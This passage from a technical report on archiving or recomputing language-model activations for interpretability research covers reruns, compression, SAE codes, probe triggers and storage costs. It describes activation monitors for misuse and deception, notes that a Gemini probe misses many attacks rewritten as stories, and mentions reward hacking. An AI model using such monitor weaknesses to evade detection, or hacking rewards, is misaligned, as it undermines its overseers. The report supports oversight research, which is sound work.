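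Ma and colleagues saved the original expert selections and forced the rerun to use them. This reduced the divergence between the two sets of token probabilities from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 they measured for Qwen3-8B, a model without experts. *Relax* (2026), which describes another training system, reports a smaller improvement of about 38% from the same method.

Kimi K2 selects 8 of 384 experts in 60 of its layers, so saving the selections at 2 bytes each takes 960 bytes per token. That is 240 times the size of the token number but only a fifteenth of the size of one layer's activations. For the reference deployment, storing a month of these records would cost about $54,000 a month.

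Rerunning the text in the original serving software should also help. Karvonen and colleagues reran conversations with the original random seed, and the rerun would have picked the same token more than 98% of the time. In their tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching from vLLM to the Hugging Face library produced much larger differences than changing the GPU setup within vLLM.

### When something is missing

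A rerun in the wrong number format can produce errors in the activations much larger than those from rounding. Providers often serve models in 8-bit or 4-bit formats to save memory and time, a practice called quantisation. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish 4-bit weights from 16-bit weights almost perfectly using compressed activations from just two tokens. Ong and colleagues found 8-bit inference much harder to distinguish from 16-bit.

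Using the right number format may not be enough to reproduce the original activations. Some 8-bit systems choose a single rounding scale for the whole batch based on its largest value, so other users' messages affect the rounding. Xin and colleagues note that such a system needs fixed scales or a separate scale for each token to give repeatable results.

Missing input is a more serious problem. Suppose an agent read a web page, and the provider kept the conversation but not the page. The page may have changed since, and every later activation depends on what the agent read. Researchers can still recompute the activations before the missing passage, but those after it will be wrong. The same applies to a deleted image or attachment. Some services also remove old reasoning or tool outputs from a conversation before the next turn, so the final transcript may differ from what the model processed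 at each step.

Recomputing the activations requires the model version that originally processed the text, because a newer model would produce its own activations instead. Old versions are cheap to store. At 2 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB and costs less than $40 a month. Keeping one usable takes more work, because the provider also has to preserve the serving software and have GPUs that can run it.

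### Making inference repeatable

A provider can avoid most of the rounding differences by using batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's replies about Feynman were identical. The kernels also have to use the same order in prefill and decode, or activations recomputed in prefill will not match the originals.

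The early versions were slow. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test on Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after improvements to attention. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch of 11 needed repeatable output, all 11 had to use the slower kernels, which reduced throughput by 56%.

Faster methods have appeared since then. *CoRun* (2026) pads work to fixed shapes so that the standard kernels split their sums the same way each time. Qi and colleagues do something similar for selected requests, and their method ran more than twice as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Both methods make output repeatable when the second run has the same shapes as the first. A prefill-only rerun has different shapes, so recomputing the activations exactly would require generating the reply one token at a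 time again, at the slower speed of decode.

Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, does work with prefill reruns. It keeps many of the fast kernels but prevents the serving system from switching between them as the batch changes. The researchers generated 512 maths answers with each of three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They then recomputed the token probabilities with prefill, and all the probabilities matched bit for bit. One of the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model. Throughput was 8 to 16% lower than with the standard settings.

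The reference deployment might need 2,000 GPUs, and making up for that loss would require about 180 to 390 more. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the extra GPUs would cost $0.33 million to $0.71 million a month. The upper end is close to the $0.80 million for storing one layer of all traffic. Exact repeatability therefore makes more financial sense for a small share of the traffic, on servers reserved for it. The guarantee applies only to the same deployment and tuned settings, so the provider has to record these with each conversation.

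### Checking a rerun with a fingerprint

A cheaper option is to accept small differences and check that the rerun is otherwise correct. The provider can compute a fingerprint, a few bytes derived from the original activations, while serving the conversation, and later compare it with one computed the same way from the rerun.

TOPLOC, the method in Ong and colleagues' paper, takes the 128 largest last-layer values from every 32 new tokens. It encodes their positions and sizes in 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token. A rerun passes if enough of the exponents match and the remaining differences are small. In the paper's tests, TOPLOC accepted every correct rerun and rejected every rerun with a different model or prompt, including prompts that differed by only a few tokens. This suggests it would also detect many reruns with a missing tool output.

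Karvonen and colleagues instead multiply the activation h by a random matrix P with very few rows, which gives a short fingerprint f = P × h. Such projections approximately preserve the distance between vectors, so if the original and the rerun have similar fingerprints, their activations are probably similar. The fingerprints took up from less than 1 byte to about 7 bytes per token, depending on the model, the hardware and the error to be detected.

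Researchers designed both methods to let customers check that a provider is running the promised model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text and then compute a valid fingerprint for it. This doesn't matter to a provider checking its own archive, which only needs to know whether the rerun matches the original. At 8 bytes per token, a month of fingerprints for the reference deployment would cost about $450 a month to store. The fingerprints can reveal a faulty rerun, but they are far too small to restore the original activations.

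### When small differences matter

An approximate copy of the activations is good enough for many research questions. For example, a good rerun will give nearly the same answer about how often a feature is active across a million conversations, or what topics it responds to. A probe adds up thousands of numbers, so small random errors tend to cancel out. But the studies above measured token probabilities and last-layer values, and didn't compare probe scores. A provider could compare them by saving the activations from a small random sample of conversations as they happen, then rerunning those conversations and scoring both sets.

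Recomputing is less reliable for cases near a threshold. A conversation that originally scored just above the threshold may score just below it on the rerun. About as many conversations would probably cross in the other direction, so the total would change little, but researchers would study a partly different set. If a mechanism occurs only 50 times a day, missing a few cases could matter.

Small differences between the original run and the rerun matter most when investigating why a model made one particular choice. If two tokens had nearly equal scores, the rerun may favour the token the model didn't pick, and an explanation based on the rerun could be wrong. Studies of expert selection have the same problem unless the provider saved the original selections. For investigating a serious incident, a live snapshot or an exactly repeatable system is safer.

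### What the provider has to keep instead

Recomputing activations later avoids most of the storage cost, but it works only while the provider still has the readable conversations and the original model weights. A month of the reference deployment's text fits on a single 30 TB drive, and anyone who got a copy of that drive could read the conversations directly.

Rules and promises about keeping text therefore limit recomputation too. If a provider deletes a conversation after 30 days, researchers have 30 days to decide whether to rerun it. Under a zero data retention contract, where the provider keeps no prompts or outputs after serving them, researchers have nothing to rerun.

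## Which layers, tokens or summaries can be kept, and what does each lose?

A provider that has deleted the text, or that needs the activations exactly as the model first computed them, has to store the activations. It can reduce the cost by storing less data per conversation. For the reference deployment, the table gives the size of each option and the cost of keeping it for all traffic over 30 days. Every row after the second covers a single layer.

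| What the provider keeps | Per token | Per conversation | Monthly bill | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 layers | 874,496 bytes | 1.75 GB | $49 million | Very little |
| Five layers | 71,680 bytes | 143 MB | $4.0 million | What each layer in between did |
| One layer | 14,336 bytes | 28.7 MB | $0.80 million | How earlier layers produced the vector |
| 50 tokens | 14,336 bytes for each one kept | 717 KB | $20,000 | Short passages |
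| 4-bit numbers | 3,588 bytes | 7.2 MB | $0.20 million | Fine differences in value |
| SAE codes | 384 bytes | 768 KB | $21,000 | Whatever the dictionary lacks |
| Average vector | – | 14.3 KB | $400 | When anything happened |
| Probe scores | 2 bytes | 4 KB | $110 | Every other question |

The savings multiply when a provider combines options. For example, storing activations for 50 tokens at 4 bits per value takes 179 KB per conversation and would cost about $5,000 a month.

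### Choosing a layer

Keeping all 61 layers lets researchers follow a mechanism from one layer to the next and recompute most of what happened inside a layer, such as its attention weights, from its input vectors. This would cost $49 million a month, so most providers would have to keep only a few layers or one.

Researchers usually train a probe on each layer and pick the layer with the most accurate probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on 113 classification tasks and used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because standard probes did best there.

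Sometimes the choice of layer depends instead on which SAEs are available. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) also used layer 20, in the chat version of the same model, because that layer had a matching SAE, although earlier work had found that accuracy on the paper's true-or-false task peaks at layer 21. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which evaluates classifiers for malicious prompts, takes raw activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B but SAE features from four layers earlier, the deepest layer with a published SAE. Comparing a classifier that uses the raw activations with one that uses the SAE features therefore mixes the effect of the SAE with the effect of the layer.

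For some properties, the choice of layer matters little. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports that probes on early layers and on the final layers both detect harmful intent with an AUC of about 0.9. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5.) Results still varied enough between models and layers that the researchers pooled evidence from several layers.

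All these methods need labelled examples of the property. They help a provider look for a mechanism already known from the laboratory, but they don't help it predict where an undiscovered one will be visible.

### When a mechanism spans several layers

Suppose that early layers detect a trigger in the user's message, middle layers combine it with something else in the conversation, and late layers change the reply. Vectors kept from one middle layer could show that the model represents the trigger, but not how the representation arose or whether later layers used it.

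Keeping two layers helps, because each layer adds its update to the residual stream:

h(40) − h(20) = update(21) + update(22) + … + update(40).

The difference gives researchers everything that those twenty layers added, though not which layer added which part.

Some tools need activations from every layer. *CLT-Forge*, a software library by Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), trains cross-layer transcoders, which replace a model's feed-forward steps with sparse features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of later ones, so researchers can graph which features cause which others. Training a transcoder requires the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward step at every layer, so an archive of a single layer isn't enough.

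If a provider keeps one layer's vectors for every token, it can recompute all the later layers without the text. Each layer needs only the previous layer's vectors, so a server could load the stored vectors for layer 20 and run layers 21 to 61, with the usual small rounding differences. Earlier layers can't be recomputed this way, so an early layer preserves more of the computation than a late one, and more of what the provider may have promised to delete.

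### Choosing tokens

Most probe studies keep activations from one token per text, usually the last. Because attention draws in information from earlier tokens, the activation vector at the last token of a user's message can summarize the whole request. One such vector takes up 14 KB, small enough to keep for every turn of a conversation. Researchers can use it to study the model's state just before it replies, but it misses events that may occur during the reply.

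A random sample of tokens draws from the whole conversation but can miss brief activity. If a mechanism is active for 20 of 2,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. The Opus 4.6 audit probably missed short passages for this reason. A provider could instead keep the tokens where a probe scores highest, or tokens at fixed points such as the start of every tool call. Either rule would capture more of the events it was designed to catch, but might miss others.

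The selection also affects which probes will work later. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares a prompt's last-token vector with its max-pooled vector at the same layer. Max-pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens. Both vectors separated harmful prompts from benign ones, but along nearly perpendicular directions, and removing the last-token direction left the max-pooled one almost intact. A probe trained on last-token vectors may therefore be useless on an archive of max-pooled ones.

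Selecting tokens also rules out running the later layers from the stored vectors, since attention needs the tokens that the provider discarded.

### Storing fewer digits

Lossless compression, which allows a file to be restored exactly, does little for activations because their last digits look almost random. In *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026), the general-purpose compressor zstd reduced 16-bit activations from GPT-2 by only about 8%, from 1,536 to 1,419 bytes per token. Goodfire reduced activations from Kimi K2 Thinking by about a quarter, but larger reductions require discarding digits.

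Draye and colleagues round each number to 8 bits, using one scale for each layer, then compress the result with zstd. This makes the files up to 3.6 times smaller and introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5%. They also report that a 300-million-token collection from Llama-3.2-1B shrank from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. But researchers can't tell from the 12.5% figure which features the compression disturbs.

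Yeung tested that more directly, on GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B. In one test, Yeung ran an existing SAE on the compressed activations and counted the features whose values correlated above 0.9 with their original values. In the other, Yeung trained a new SAE on the compressed activations and counted how many of the original features it recovered. The table gives the results for layer 6 of GPT-2 small.

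| Storage format | Bytes per token | Features intact in the existing SAE | Features recovered by a new SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,536 | 100% | 59% |
| 8-bit, standardised | 772 | 100% | 53% |
| 4-bit, standardised | 388 | 100% | 38% |
| 4-bit, one scale per token | 388 | 37% | 16% |
| Uncompressed, different random start | 3,072 | – | 23% |

The recovery figures in the last column are less worrying than they look because SAE training is itself unstable. Changing a millionth of the values by the smallest possible amount reduced recovery to 70.5%, and using a different random start reduced it to 23%. Yeung uses that 23% as a floor. By this standard, storing standardised 4-bit numbers changes the new dictionary less than the arbitrary choice of random start does.

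The two 4-bit formats differ in how they handle outliers, the few residual stream coordinates with values far larger than the rest. Suppose one coordinate is 700 and the others are around 5. If the whole vector shares one scale, 4 bits allow steps of about 100, so every 5 rounds to 0. The standardised format first subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its typical spread, which puts all coordinates on a similar scale. The standardised formats in the table also apply a random rotation, but 4-bit storage did equally well without it.

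Zstd made files in the failed format another 2.65 times smaller, because so many values had ended up at the same few levels. It made standardised 4-bit numbers only 1.28 times smaller. Part of CLT-Forge's saving may come from the same effect, since it uses one scale for a whole layer.

The choice of format probably matters more in large models. In Pythia's layer 16, a new SAE recovered 0.8% of the features with the 4-bit format that uses one scale per token, and 26.1% with the standardised version. The floor was 18.4%. Kimi K2 is hundreds of times larger than Pythia, so a provider should repeat the test on its own model. Yeung estimates that the test takes four training runs and two evaluation passes per layer.

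On a sentiment task and a news-topic task, the accuracy of probes trained on standardised 4-bit activations was within about a tenth of a percentage point of that of probes trained on the original activations. Accuracy fell by about 6 points when the 4-bit activations used one scale per token instead.

For the reference deployment, standardised 4-bit storage would cut the cost of keeping one layer to $0.20 million a month, and most questions could still be investigated later. Yeung counted only features that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens, about 40% of the dictionary, so the tests did not cover mechanisms as rare as one in a million. There is no obvious reason why rounding should damage a rare feature more than a common one of the same strength, but a provider could check by rounding activations from laboratory examples of the mechanism.

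### Storing SAE codes

An SAE code lists the features that are active at a token and the strength of each. With 4 bytes for a feature's number and 2 bytes for its strength, 64 active features take up

64 × 6 = 384 bytes,

which is 37 times less than the 14,336 bytes of the original vector. Researchers can search the codes for any feature or combination of features, count how often it occurs and list the conversations. They can also rebuild an approximate vector by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, and run a new probe on the result.

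Sparse autoencoder (SAE) codes for all 61 layers of Kimi K2 would take 23,424 bytes per token, only 1.6 times as much as raw activations from one layer. Computing the codes is harder than storing them. With a dictionary of 131,072 features, a standard SAE does about 0.94 billion multiplications per token, roughly 3% of the work Kimi K2 does for the same token. Running an SAE at every layer would take about 1.8 times as much computation as the model itself.

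Codes can also be read only with the dictionary that produced them. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs on the same activations from different random starts. In five of their models, two such SAEs shared only 47 to 63% of their features. A provider that replaces its SAE can't translate the old codes exactly into the new features, so it has to keep the old dictionary and search the two archives separately.

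### Training the dictionary on less data

An SAE has to train on raw activations before it can produce codes. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) show in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that this training needs much less storage than people assumed. They kept the amount of training fixed and varied how many different activations the SAE saw, from fresh activations at every step to a small buffer repeated 128 times.

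Koriagin and colleagues trained most of their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. Quality rose quickly as the buffer of stored activations grew, then levelled off. Over a training run of 1.28 billion tokens, an SAE with about 16,000 features needed only 20 million different activations to come within half a percentage point of the best explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. This cut storage 64-fold, from 9.54 TiB to 152.6 GiB. An SAE with about 128,000 features needed 160 million activations, an 8-fold reduction. The curves had the same shape at an early and a late layer, in three other models, and on mathematics and code. Each SAE in the main experiment was trained only once, so small differences between neighbouring buffer sizes may be noise.

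Storing 160 million activations from the reference deployment, at 14,336 bytes per token, would take 2.3 TB and cost about $43 a month. Storage would therefore not be an obstacle to training a dictionary on real traffic, unless the buffer has to be far larger for Kimi K2 than for Llama.

Reusing activations doesn't help anyone observe a rare event, because the SAE sees the same conversations again. If a feature occurs with probability p in each independent sample, a buffer of U samples misses it with probability

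(1 − p)^U.

Tokens from one conversation are not independent, so for a rare mechanism, counting conversations makes more sense than counting tokens. A buffer of 20 million tokens holds 10,000 reference conversations and has about a 1% chance of including a case of the one-in-a-million mechanism. Training the SAE on the buffer 64 times leaves that chance at 1%, while using 1.28 billion fresh tokens would raise it to about 47%. If the buffer contained one case, the SAE would be trained on it 64 times, but researchers would still have only one observation.

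Explained variance would not reveal the problem, because it averages over all tokens. An SAE can reach the plateau without a feature for something that happens once in a million conversations. A provider that knows about the mechanism could add laboratory examples to the buffer, hoping the SAE learns a feature for it.

How much an SAE loses also depends on the text it was trained on. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that, for Gemma-2-9B, SAEs trained on clinical text reconstructed activations from such text with less error than Google's general-purpose SAEs, and that less of the remaining error had a simple linear structure. This is a reason for providers to train SAEs on their own traffic.

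In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) build a dictionary in about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE. They go through activations and add each one that the existing entries can't reproduce well enough. They used this method on Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. Every entry is a real activation, though, so a dictionary built from live traffic would contain users' data.

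### Averages and probe scores

An average replaces all 2,000 vectors in a conversation with one. Researchers can still apply a new linear probe to it, because the probe's score on the average vector equals the average of its scores on the tokens:

w · mean(h) + b = mean(w · h + b).

Averaging over tokens suits properties that last, such as the language or general subject of a conversation, but it records brief events poorly. If a probe scores 10 on twenty tokens of a 2,000-token conversation and 0 on the rest, the average is 0.1, and ordinary differences between conversations could easily hide it. Averaging also removes the order of events, so researchers can't tell whether a representation appeared before or after the model acted.

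Another option is to list every SAE feature that fired at least once in a conversation, with its highest strength. If 5,000 different features fired in each conversation, each list would be 30 KB, and storing the lists for all traffic would cost about $840 a month. The list would record a brief spike, but not when it happened or which features were active together.

Probe scores are the cheapest record to keep. Storing one 2-byte score for every token costs $110 a month, and storing only the highest score in each conversation costs about six cents a month. Scores can show how often a known signal occurs, in which conversations, and whether its frequency changes over time.

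One probe may not cover a whole subject. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general probe for deception improved AUC by only 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that a provider could achieve the larger gain in advance if it knew which type to expect.

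A high probe score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, removing 16 SAE features at a time while the model judged statements true or false. Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe changed about 6% of the answers, while removing aligned features that also had a strong estimated influence on the answer changed 12%. Researchers need the activations to run such experiments, and they can't distinguish the two sets of features from probe scores alone.

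### Questions that come too late

The main objection to summaries is that they limit what researchers can investigate later. A probe score measures only the property the probe was trained to detect. SAE codes are less restrictive, because researchers can search them for combinations of features that nobody considered when the codes were saved. But the codes record only what the SAE's dictionary can represent, and a newly discovered mechanism could be in the part of the activation they leave out.

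In symbols, an activation is h = ĥ + e, where ĥ is the vector rebuilt from the code and e is the error. Leaving out the probe's constant, its score splits the same way:

w · h = w · ĥ + w · e.

An archive of SAE codes preserves the SAE's reconstruction of each activation but loses the error e. The size of e gives some idea of the risk, but the usual measure, the share of total variance explained, can be badly misleading. The outliers that spoil 4-bit storage also make most of the variation between activations lie along a single direction, so an SAE that reproduces this direction gets an excellent score even if it does poorly on everything else. In an extreme case from Delisle and Tan, an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. Across the models they compared, SAEs with 64 active features missed 12 to 33% of this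 remaining variance.

Delisle and Tan used fairly small SAEs trained on Wikipedia text. More training may not remove the problem, since the best SAE in Koriagin and colleagues' main experiment, with 32 active features, still left 28% of the variance unexplained. The two figures aren't directly comparable. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers use "dark matter" for several different measures of what SAEs leave out.

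Delisle and Tan also partly remedy this by removing the main direction before training and adding it back afterwards. This cut the error outside that direction by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 5% in the other models they tested. An archive would need to store one extra number (2 bytes) per token to do this.

How much the missing part matters depends on the question being studied. Tiwari and colleagues tested a published probe for reward hacking in Qwen3-8B, meaning code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. The SAE's reconstruction kept 26% of the probe's signal, and the other 74% was in the reconstruction error. A provider that had stored only the SAE's codes would have lost most of the evidence for a behaviour that safety researchers particularly want to find. This was a side experiment with one probe and one SAE, so it shows that a large loss is possible but not how common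 it is.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports a more favourable result for SAE features. It compares them with raw activations at the same layer of Gemma-2-27B, about two thirds of the way through the model. The features largely preserved the signal for detecting deception, but did not clearly improve detection.

The broadest comparison is by Kantamneni and colleagues, who added SAE probes to a set of standard methods and used validation data to choose the best method for each of 113 tasks. The SAE probe was chosen for 14 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no overall benefit when examples were scarce or unbalanced, and they often did worse than a plain probe when the test data differed from the training data. The last result is the most relevant here because real traffic usually differs from laboratory prompts. However, each SAE probe used at most 128 features,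 and a probe that used the whole SAE code might lose less.

A Google DeepMind team found that its SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent, but researchers disagree about what such results show. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in a debate with team members that even a perfect SAE might not help a probe generalise, so a poor result doesn't prove that the SAE missed something. The team thought the gap was large enough to suggest that its SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. One member still saw SAEs as useful for discovery and for generating hypotheses. Archived SAE codes would serve roughly that purpose by helping researchers find conversations worth examining, but they are a risky substitute for the activations.

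Operators can respond to the objection by keeping a small full-precision sample alongside the summaries. The reference deployment could store SAE codes for all traffic for $21,000 a month, and raw activations from one layer for a random 1% of conversations for another $8,000. The total is less than 4% of the cost of storing that layer for all traffic.

The provider could use the sample to measure what its codes lose on real traffic, by running each probe on both versions of the same conversations. It could also train new probes and dictionaries on the sampled activations. Over 30 days, the sample would contain 15 million conversations and, on average, 15 cases of the one-in-a-million mechanism.

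Suppose researchers discover the mechanism three weeks later and can identify some of those 15 cases. They can train a probe and test whether it works on the SAE codes. If it does, they can search the other 99% of the traffic for the remaining cases, about 1,485 on average. If the signal is in the part that the SAE left out, they can't find those cases unless the provider still has the text, and the study has to rely on the 15. A larger random sample would help only in proportion to its cost, so a provider that wants more raw cases has to select conversations non-randomly.

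## When should a full snapshot be taken?

A provider can use triggered capture to choose which conversations to store. It calculates a signal that takes little compute for every conversation. When the signal meets a fixed rule, called the trigger, the provider saves a full snapshot, which is the residual stream for every token at every layer, or at as many layers as its budget allows. For all other conversations, it keeps only a score or nothing.

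### What can serve as a trigger

A probe score takes less computation than any other signal from inside the model. A probe on one layer of Kimi K2 takes 7,168 multiplications per token, less than a four-millionth of what the model does for the same token. A probe can also use every layer, because it needs the activations only for a moment. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a probe on all the layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to detect requests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The probe missed more attacks when they gave it fewer layers.

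To score a reply while the model is still writing it, Cunningham and colleagues use a running average:

s(t) = a × z(t) + (1 − a) × s(t−1),

where z(t) is the probe's raw score at token t and a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The server has to remember only one number per conversation between tokens, and a single odd token is unlikely to set off the trigger.

A text classifier reads the words instead. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model scores every run of a company's fault-finding agent. The agent makes hundreds of runs a day, each with several dozen steps, so scoring them all fits a routine budget. At 50 million conversations a day, running a second model on every conversation is expensive.

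One compromise is to probe a small second model that processes the same text, as in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses SAE probes on Llama-3.1-8B to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents. The probes cost 10 to 500 times less than prompting larger models that perform about as well. A probe like this can select conversations for a full snapshot, but the provider still has to record the main model's activations to study it.

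Agents also produce signals that can trigger a snapshot without a classifier. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), which proposes a database for agent runs, lists retries, timeouts and error codes among the records that can trigger alerts. Taking a snapshot on each tool error would capture the model's activations from just before the failure, but would miss a run in which the model cheated without causing a tool error.

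User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to build a classifier for, but few users file them, and users can't report a mechanism that leaves the reply looking normal. The remaining option is to take snapshots at random, regardless of content.

### Recovering what came before the trigger

By the time a trigger fires, most of the activations researchers want no longer exist. If a probe crosses its threshold at the 1,500th token, the server has already overwritten the vectors for the first 1,499. A text classifier that waits for the finished reply fires after the activations for the whole reply are gone, and a user's report may arrive days later.

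The provider could start recording when the trigger fires, but the recording would omit the earlier steps, which probably contain whatever set off the mechanism. The capture library that Yu and colleagues built can start at that point, because it checks its list of requests to record before each step of the model.

A buffer solves this by holding recent activations for all conversations and deleting them if no trigger fires in time. If the reference deployment ran on 250 servers with eight GPUs each, every server would produce about 4 GB of activations per second across all layers. The 2 GB buffers that Yu and colleagues reserved on each GPU would fill in about four seconds, so a longer buffer has to be in main memory or on local disks. Each server would need about 240 GB to hold a minute of activations and about 7.3 TB to hold half an hour. Half an hour of activations from a single layer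 would need only 120 GB.

The necessary buffer length depends on how quickly the trigger reaches a decision. In August 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system for model runs with access to tools and networks. Activation classifiers check every token the model generates and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. A provider with a similar system could keep a short buffer for everyone and extend it only for conversations the classifiers flag. If they flagged 5.5% of conversations, holding the activations from all layers of those conversations for half an hour would take about 400 GB per server.

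Buffering requires the server to copy out every conversation's activations, including the 99.9% or more that it will delete. This copying slows the server, and the reference deployment would need 120 extra GPUs to make up for it, at a cost of about $220,000 a month.

Rerunning the text is much cheaper. When a probe fires, the server still has the tokens, because it uses them to continue the reply, and the right version of the model is already loaded. If the trigger selects 50,000 conversations a day, rerunning them all would cost about $40. The rerun has the small rounding differences described earlier, but these should rarely change whether a probe fires. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes and found that, for a fixed prompt, a probe trained with one batch size and numerical precision works with another.

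For most research, then, it makes sense to score conversations live and rerun the ones that the trigger selects. A buffer is worth keeping when researchers need the exact original values or when part of the input will not be available later. Random sampling requires neither a buffer nor a rerun, because the provider can select a conversation before its first token and record all of it as it happens.

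### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google has put probes into its Gemini service. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain how they developed them. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with a cyberattack from the user's input alone. This is difficult because legitimate security questions look similar. For example, a student might ask how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

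Kramár and colleagues trained probes on activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 3,175 examples, nearly all short prompts. They then tested the probes on attacks hidden in entire code repositories, in prompts that could approach a million tokens.

Earlier probe designs failed this test. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of the long attacks, because a few suspicious sentences hardly affect an average over so much text. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88%. A linear probe that takes the highest value of a running average missed fewer than 2%, but it also flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, probably because a very long text gives a probe many chances to score high by accident.

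The new designs detect short passages that score high. MultiMax has several scoring units, called heads, and adds up each head's highest score on any single token. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a more elaborate variant of MultiMax.

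| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, running average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
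| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

The weighted error covers nine test sets, including some that the table leaves out, and counts a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The best probes have a weighted error close to that of a prompted language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, with an error of 2.38%, but training cost 22 times as much.

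All of the classifiers are fairly easy to fool. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and the classifier Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model in a cascade. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as an attack if it is above an upper one. Only prompts between the two thresholds go to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges are wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that, on a different task, a cascade that sent the probe's least certain cases to a language model also did better than either part alone.

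These results concern detecting misuse, not collecting research data. They are good evidence that a provider can afford to score live traffic with a probe, but they do not show that anyone saves snapshots of the conversations the probe flags. Kramár and colleagues saved activations to disk to train and test their probes, but they produced those activations by running prepared prompts through the model. Some of the prompts came from real users, with personal details removed.

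A research trigger would also treat uncertain cases differently from a misuse monitor, which sends them to a language model for a verdict. Researchers might want to keep some of these cases whatever the verdict, because a mechanism that differs slightly from the laboratory version would probably get a middling score.

### Probes in other services

Anthropic tested a cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier and that the combined system flagged 0.05% for refusal. In the reference deployment, all-layer snapshots of 5.5% of conversations would take up 4.8 PB a day, while snapshots of 0.05% would take up 44 TB.

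Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since extended the method to cyberattacks. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced new cyber probes for Claude Opus 4.6 that measure activations as the model generates a response. OpenAI reports in its September 2026 post *Path to Astra* that it added activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse. These are also misuse monitors, but a provider that already runs one has most of what it needs for a research trigger. Adding another probe would take very little computation.

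### False positives set the bill

Suppose the reference deployment has a trigger that catches 80% of the conversations in which the one-in-a-million mechanism fires and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. If N is the number of conversations, p the rate of the mechanism, r the share of real cases caught and f the false-positive rate, the number of snapshots is

N × (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

With 50 million conversations a day, this gives 40 real cases and about 50,000 false alarms. Snapshots of these conversations at all layers take about 87 TB a day. If the provider deletes them after 30 days, storage costs $49,000 a month, a thousandth of the bill for keeping snapshots of every conversation.

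The next table changes only the false-positive rate. The trigger catches the same 40 cases a day in every row.

| False-positive rate | Snapshots per day | Snapshots per real case | Data per day, all layers | Monthly bill, all layers | Monthly bill, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 2.75 million | 69,000 | 4.8 PB | $2.7 million | $44,000 |
| 1% | 500,000 | 12,500 | 870 TB | $490,000 | $8,000 |
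| 0.1% | 50,000 | 1,250 | 87 TB | $49,000 | $800 |
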